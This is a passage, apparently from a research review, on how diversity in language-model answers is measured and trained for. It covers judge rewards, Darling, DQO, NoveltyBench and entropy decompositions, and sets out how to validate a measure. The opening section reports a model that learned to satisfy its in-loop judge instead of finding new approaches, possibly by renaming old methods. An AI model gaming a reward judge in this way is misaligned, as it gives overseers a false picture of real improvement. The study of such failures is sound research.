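According to the held-out judge, all three versions left the model with fewer approaches than GRPO alone did. The gaps of 0.29 to 0.36 are well above the variation between GRPO runs. But according to the in-loop judge, two of the three versions were slightly ahead of GRPO. With the 1/√n bonus, the number of approaches fell from its starting value by 18% according to the in-loop judge and by 38% according to the held-out judge.

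The order of the judges also reversed. GPT-5.2 had counted more approaches than Qwen3.5 in the untrained model and after plain GRPO, but it counted fewer after every version of the judge reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy the in-loop judge's particular preferences instead of finding new approaches. This is the most natural explanation, since if one judge were simply stricter than the other, it would have counted fewer approaches every time. The counts don't show which features of the solutions influenced the in-loop judge, but one possibility is that the model gave old methods new names.

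The held-out judge, GPT-5.2, isn't perfect either. It was validated against human labels on solutions that base models wrote before any training against a judge, and it may be less accurate on text shaped by such training. The judge-reward experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of task. Lee and colleagues say that tests on larger models are needed to show whether the failure is general.

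### Results that point the other way

Li and colleagues had much more success with a similar idea. Their method, Darling, uses a classifier to determine which of a model's responses to a prompt are equivalent. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun, those two each score 2/3 and the others score 1. Darling multiplies this share by a quality score, so an irrelevant response gets a low score even if it is unusual.

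They trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested them on NoveltyBench, a collection of prompts that call for varied responses. The table compares the number of distinct answers per prompt with distinct-4.

| | 8B: distinct answers | 8B: distinct-4 | 70B: distinct answers | 70B: distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
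| GRPO alone | 2.08 | 92.8% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Darling reversed the loss of distinct answers under GRPO and also received higher quality ratings. Distinct-4 would have been a poor measure of that loss. GRPO cut the smaller model's distinct answers by 61% but hardly changed its distinct-4 score, and in the larger model distinct-4 rose while the number of distinct answers fell.

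Some of the new variety was clearly substantive. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the 70B model recommended Amazon all four times before the training. Afterwards it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. Grouping the answers by shop gives an entropy of 1.04. Mutual entailment would probably treat all four answers as different, which gives 1.39. Most of the increase from zero is therefore a real change in conclusions, and the rest comes from added details.

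The classifier that measured the result wasn't fully independent of the one that supplied the reward, because both learned from the same human labels. Any quirk in those labels could have affected both the training and the test. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 are at least separate models, although they followed the same instructions about what counts as an approach.

Even a reward for unusual wording can add new conclusions on open-ended prompts. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of unique 4-grams, the 8B model averaged 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 2.28 for GRPO with the same training settings. When asked to recommend a city and give a short reason, models trained with DQO also named a wider range of cities than those trained with GRPO. The city's name makes up much of the answer, so changing the recommendation is one of the easiest ways to change the embedding.

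The same task shows why DQO uses a determinant. A version that rewarded mean pairwise distance concentrated on two cities. If two embeddings point one way and two point the opposite way, their mean distance is 1.33, higher than the 1.00 for four embeddings at right angles. DQO's determinant term is 1.61 for the two opposite pairs, the same as for four identical answers. It is 2.77 for the four embeddings at right angles.

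The favourable evidence in mathematics is less direct. On four sets of competition problems, Li and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct. Darling raised this chance by 7.6 percentage points over GRPO for a 4B model and by 10.2 for a 14B model. But finding a correct answer more often doesn't show that the correct solutions use more approaches. Li and colleagues trained the classifier for this experiment on labels from another language model, which they instructed to also treat meaningful differences in crucial intermediate steps as different strategies.

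Hu and colleagues claim more directly that DIVER's gains are "not merely surface-level variations". They had a judge model rank solutions from several training methods for completeness, consistency, relevance and efficiency, and DIVER's came first in 76.4% of cases. This is evidence that the individual solutions were good, but it can't show that they differed in approach, because ten excellent solutions could all use the same approach.

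More varied wording can accompany worse results. In the DQO experiments on school-level maths problems, a method that favours improbable solutions raised distinct-4 from GRPO's 0.32 to 0.86, but the chance that at least one of ten answers was correct fell from 87.9% to 80.4%. DQO raised distinct-4 only to 0.42, but increased that chance to 91.2%.

Lee and colleagues also tried training on examples instead of rewarding a score. They fine-tuned one model on responses that solve each problem by three different approaches, and another on responses that present one approach in three formats. When each model wrote three solutions to an OlympiadBench problem, 67.6% of the first model's solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% of the second's. The two models were almost equally accurate when given an ordinary prompt for a single solution. The researchers also counted phrases such as "another approach"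 to check that the first model was looking for alternatives. The second model used these phrases about 70% as often as the first, so the phrases alone are weak evidence that a new approach follows.

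## Measuring conclusions and reasoning directly, and testing the measure

The most direct way to find out whether ten answers disagree is to write down each answer's conclusion and count the different conclusions. A researcher can then label the approach in each answer and count those separately. This takes more work than computing a distance between texts, but the result is much easier to interpret.

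### Three levels of variety

The *chain rule* for entropy shows how these counts fit together. It splits the entropy of a response set into three parts:

H(response) = H(conclusion) + H(approach given conclusion) + H(wording given both)

The middle term is the average entropy of the approaches among answers with the same conclusion, weighted by how common each conclusion is. The last term is the average remaining entropy among answers that share both a conclusion and an approach, weighted by how common each combination is.

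Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the question about the street. Six say yes, three because fewer people would be hit and three because shops would sell more. Four say no, all because deliveries would be late. The three terms, in nats, are

conclusion: −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.67

approach: 0.6 × log 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42

wording: 0.3 × log 3 + 0.3 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 4 = 1.21

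They add up to 2.30. The table compares this set with two others.

| Ten differently worded answers | Conclusion | Approach | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six yes for two reasons, four no for one reason | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 2.30 |
| Ten rewordings of one argument | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Ten yes, with five reasons given twice each | 0 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The total is ln 10 for any ten texts that all differ, so it can't show whether the model disagrees with itself. With accurate grouping, semantic entropy would be the sum of the conclusion and approach columns. It would be 1.09 for the first set, whose answers split six to four, and 1.61 for the third, whose answers all agree, so the third set would look more diverse. Reporting the levels separately avoids this problem.

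The split illustrates what to report but isn't a precise instrument. The figures depend on the order of the levels. In the first set, each reason leads to only one conclusion, so starting with approaches would give 1.09 for approach and 0 for conclusion. Starting with conclusions makes sense if the aim is to find disagreement. Small samples are also a bigger problem here, because each level divides the answers further. If one in ten of the model's "no" answers gave another reason, that reason would be absent from a set with four "no" answers 66% of the time. The raw counts should therefore appear beside the entropies. They also show which side had the majority, which can't be determined from the entropies.

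### Getting the conclusion out of an answer

Comparing whole answers can make extra detail look like disagreement. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, studied systems that pass a question from a small model to a larger one if the small model's answers vary too much. When they asked for the capital of Australia, several answers named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. Grouping the answers by mutual entailment gave close to the maximum entropy, although nearly all of them agreed. The researchers fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each response and comparing only those.

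Extraction can introduce its own errors. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, the extraction program kept only the last sentence of each response and searched it for the right answer. One response said that George Rankin was a politician, then added where he had served. The program discarded the first sentence and marked the response wrong. In a preliminary sample, searching the full response raised measured accuracy from 12% to 28% for the larger model and from 4% to 12% for the smaller one. The output gave no sign of the fault, because the low scores made the models look weak.

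The same fault could badly distort a diversity study. Answers about policy often end with a caveat or an offer of further help, so if ten answers make the same recommendation but end with different remarks, the study could count ten conclusions. If the extractor has to quote the sentence it relied on, a person can spot such errors quickly.

The format of the comparison can affect the result. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer before testing for entailment. When Pishehvar and colleagues did this with a template that labelled the question and the answer, their entailment model failed to match nearly identical answers.

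Some answers have more than one conclusion. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had 15 models write 50 metaphors about time each. A language model, Claude Fable 5, then recorded what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. However, 132 responses offered a menu of several metaphors instead of choosing one, and this made a large difference to the result:

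| | Share with a river | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 responses, counting every metaphor | 80.5% | 6.23 |
| The 617 responses that committed to one metaphor | 85.1% | 1.86 |

The effective number is exp(H), the number of equally common comparisons that would have the same entropy H. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the metaphors a reader would come across, while the second describes which metaphor a model picks when it gives only one. Most of the lists of metaphors came from five models, so ranking models by the first figure would partly rank them by how often they write lists.

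Hedged or vague answers are hard to classify. A response such as "it depends on the traffic" may be a conditional yes, a refusal to decide or a third position. Leaving such answers out makes the model look more decisive than it is, while giving each its own group may overstate disagreement. It is safer to fix a few categories in advance, such as yes, no, conditional and no position, and to report how many answers fit none of them.

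That last number can affect the results a good deal. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for original or unexpected metaphors on twelve topics. With the two most effective prompts, the share of responses that the labeller couldn't assign to one idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The most common idea's share of all responses fell from 39% to between 18% and 20%. Part of this fall came from the rise in unclassifiable responses. If the most common idea had kept its 48% share of the classifiable responses while 45% of all responses became unclassifiable, its overall share would have dropped to 26%. But its share of the classifiable responses also fell, to about 34%, so part of the change was real.

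The same experiment directly compared an embedding score with a count of ideas. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled an embedding measure of how many directions the responses spread over, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the researchers couldn't distinguish that rise from chance. The unclassifiable responses make the count of ideas less reliable too, but these results don't support reporting a threefold increase in ideas.

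### How studies of open-ended answers define sameness

Answers to story prompts and requests for recommendations often have no yes-or-no conclusion to extract, so researchers need another definition of "the same answer". *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses *functional equivalence*, under which two answers are different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent. To score a model, the benchmark takes ten answers to each prompt, groups the equivalent ones and counts the groups.

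This definition matches what many users want from several answers, but it doesn't separate conclusions from approaches. Someone deciding about the street could benefit from reading the arguments about both injuries and shops, so DIFFERENT REASONS could count as two answers. A high count can also come from poor answers. Llama-3.2-1B had the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, at 6.74 out of ten. Gemma 2 2B had 5.66, but on a measure that gives credit only for answers that are both new and good, it scored 4.63 out of a possible 10 and the Llama model scored 2.81.

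To do the sorting, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, trained a classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. The main text gives an accuracy of 79%, but an appendix gives 71.0%. Both give an F1 score of 0.811, which combines the share of predicted matches that are right with the share of real matches that the classifier finds. If the F1 score refers to equivalent pairs, 79% accuracy means that the classifier correctly identified about 45 equivalent pairs and 34 different ones. At 71%, it would have identified about 62 and 9, which would be very little evidence that it can recognise different answers.

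A test on 100 pairs also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. According to the list of contributions, one author did the labelling, so the classifier may have learned one person's idea of what would benefit a user. The test still measures the right thing, because people judged whether two answers were equivalent.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measure sameness by embedding similarity. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, which they interpret as a pronounced lack of variety. They also collected 31,250 human annotations, with 25 people judging each example. These people judged how good an answer was or which of two was better, so their ratings can't show whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 means that two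 answers express the same idea.

For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers have an average similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. The current version of the paper says this is not a matched baseline, and work by Schaeffer and colleagues shows why. They used a language model's labels and, separately, clusters of embeddings to find pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the clusters. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8, so a similarity that high doesn't establish that two answers share an idea.

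Some of the original finding still holds after this comparison. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But neither study can show whether models vary less than people do, and a river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

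### When people disagree about what counts as the same view

On questions of value, even careful readers may not agree on how to group the answers. If a model recommends closing a street to all cars except those of residents, a clean-air campaigner could count the answer as support for closing the street, while a resident who drives could count it as support for keeping the street open. "Eating meat is wrong, but it should stay legal" and "Eating meat is wrong, and the state should ban it" express the same view about ethics and opposite views about the law. More training for annotators won't settle such cases, because the right grouping depends on what someone wants to know.

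Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only in relation to a context, so the people who use an AI system, evaluate it or are affected by it should specify which differences matter and how to measure them. Jain and colleagues define meaningful differences by type of task. Rios-Sialer's proposal also considers who is asking, so two groups may need different measures for the same prompt.

Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse, and recorded the nurse's gender and the kind of relationship. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the model usually wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. A measure of functional equivalence might count two stories as the same if they differed only in the nurse's gender. That is reasonable for a reader who wants a new plot, but it would hide the differences in gender that Rios-Sialer was studying.

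People sometimes disagree about how much variety is right. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and eight people at their institution for the best car to get in 2023. All five of the GPT-4o answers they print recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while the eight people named eight different cars. The researchers acknowledge that users may want a consistent recommendation. Each person would probably also give the same answer if asked again.

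The main danger of defining diversity separately for each case is that a researcher could try several definitions and report the one with the most striking result. To prevent this, the researcher should write the definition down before sampling any answers and publish examples of pairs of answers that count as the same or different. If two definitions are equally reasonable, reporting both results is better than averaging them.

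### Testing a measure before relying on it

Any measure, including a judge model that extracts conclusions, needs testing on the kind of answers it will score. A good first test is a set of controls like the street sentences, with the same four kinds of variant for each of several dozen starting answers. Besides adding negations, the reversals should change quantities, the scope of a rule and the strength of an obligation, as Frias recommends. He read the tests supplied with four software components that compare texts by cosine similarity, and found no pair with similar wording and opposite decisions.

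If the measure is meant to track approaches, the controls also need pairs like DIFFERENT REASONS and pairs that give one reason in different words. A measure of conclusions should be unaffected by either kind of difference.

Word overlap has to be matched by calculation because people can't match it reliably by eye. In Frias's first handwritten collection, groups that should have had the same average overlap had averages of 0.721 and 0.520. He discarded that collection and built the one for his two-by-two comparison by computing the overlap for each starting sentence.

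Comparing a new measure with a trivial one on the same test also helps. Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict when a small model would get an arithmetic problem wrong. They first accepted its AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs as a success. Then they ranked the problems by the number of digits and operations, which requires no model, and got 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, semantic entropy scored 0.871 and a difficulty ranking only 0.649. Semantic entropy looked about equally good on both sets of problems until the researchers added the baseline. For a diversity measure, the obvious baselines are word overlap and difference in length. If either separates the controls just as well, the new measure adds nothing on that test.

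The next check is to sample answers at several temperatures, remove the incoherent ones and have people label the conclusions in a random selection from each temperature. Some rise in the measure is acceptable, since a higher temperature can bring out real minority views. But if the measure keeps rising while the mix of labelled conclusions stays the same, it is tracking something other than disagreement between the conclusions.

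The labels should come from people or from a judge that wasn't used to train the model. Otherwise the model may have learned to satisfy that judge, as in the experiment where a judge used in training and a separate one disagreed about whether variety had increased. Schaeffer and colleagues cite further evidence that judge models prefer text resembling their own and that their ratings change with the wording of the instructions. Using two judges from different companies helps, but both can make the same mistake. A judge that agrees with people on clear pairs of algebra solutions may still do badly on policy answers, so people should check some of the labels for each new kind of question.

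Researchers should then test the measure on answers and controls written by someone who had no part in developing it. Frias's most promising repair worked on his own examples but was close to chance on separately written ones. Pishehvar and colleagues also saw a method fail on a second test. The method looked up how models had done on similar questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.908 on artificial arithmetic to 0.518 on GSM8K. They had predicted this drop before running the second test because, in the arithmetic problems, similar embeddings mostly meant similar difficulty.

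Small tests can give unreliable results. In a pilot with 15 questions, Pishehvar and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gave to its own words predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.857. With 96 questions, the AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Sampling new answers to the same 96 questions changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.037, so the researchers treat differences under about 0.04 as noise. Anyone testing a diversity measure can estimate its noise by sampling two sets of answers from the same model and comparing their scores. A claimed difference between two models should be clearly larger than the difference between those scores.

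The test also needs labels for what the measure is supposed to detect. On the arithmetic problems, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.613 and 0.666 when the task was to predict whether the larger model would correct the small one. That outcome depends on the larger model, whose answers were not used to compute the score. Similarly, a diversity measure should be tested against labels for whether two answers share a conclusion or an approach, rather than labels for whether an answer is wrong.

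Schaeffer and colleagues report that no measure of sameness in meaning has passed such a test at the scale of current claims, with real users' open-ended prompts, many answers to each prompt, and a cut-off based on human judgments. Studying a single question is much easier, because a person can read a few hundred answers and label them all.

### What no sample of outputs can settle

Even a perfect measure describes only the sampled answers. If all ten recommend closing the street, the model could still oppose closure as much as 26% of the time, based on the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. With 300 unanimous answers, that limit falls to 1%. The limit applies only to the prompt sampled, so more samples from it don't show how the model would answer if the question mentioned a hospital on the street.

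Rios-Sialer describes a language model as a tree of all the texts it could write, in which every opening leads to its own branch with its own probabilities. When the story about the nurse opened with a male nurse, the model wrote more same-sex relationships than when the opening left the nurse's gender unspecified. A researcher who sampled only from the original prompt could easily have missed this.

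Varying the prompt helps, but a question that can include or leave out 20 details has more than a million versions, too many to try them all. Suppose a researcher tests 300 at random, with one answer each, and every answer reaches the same conclusion. The model could still give the opposite answer every time to about 10,000 of the untested versions. If it does so only when two particular details occur together, random testing may take a long time to find the combination. Random testing also can't show the effect of a detail that nobody thought to include.

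Output samples also can't show which internal process produced an answer. A model might answer "56" to 7 × 8 because it memorised the product or because it calculated it, and the text is the same either way. A network's internal workings affect its text only through the probabilities it gives each next token. Two networks that always give the same probabilities will produce the same distribution of answers, so sampling can't distinguish them, however differently they work inside.

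Written reasons only partly solve this problem. Rahman and colleagues check whether the reasoning in a response supports its answer. In mathematics, science and graph problems, the model that learned best from a few examples had the most variety among responses that passed this check, though not always the most variety overall. But a response can pass even if the model settled on its answer before writing the argument. To find out whether the argument about injuries led a model to recommend closing the street, researchers would have to examine or alter its internal activations and see whether the recommendation depends on them.
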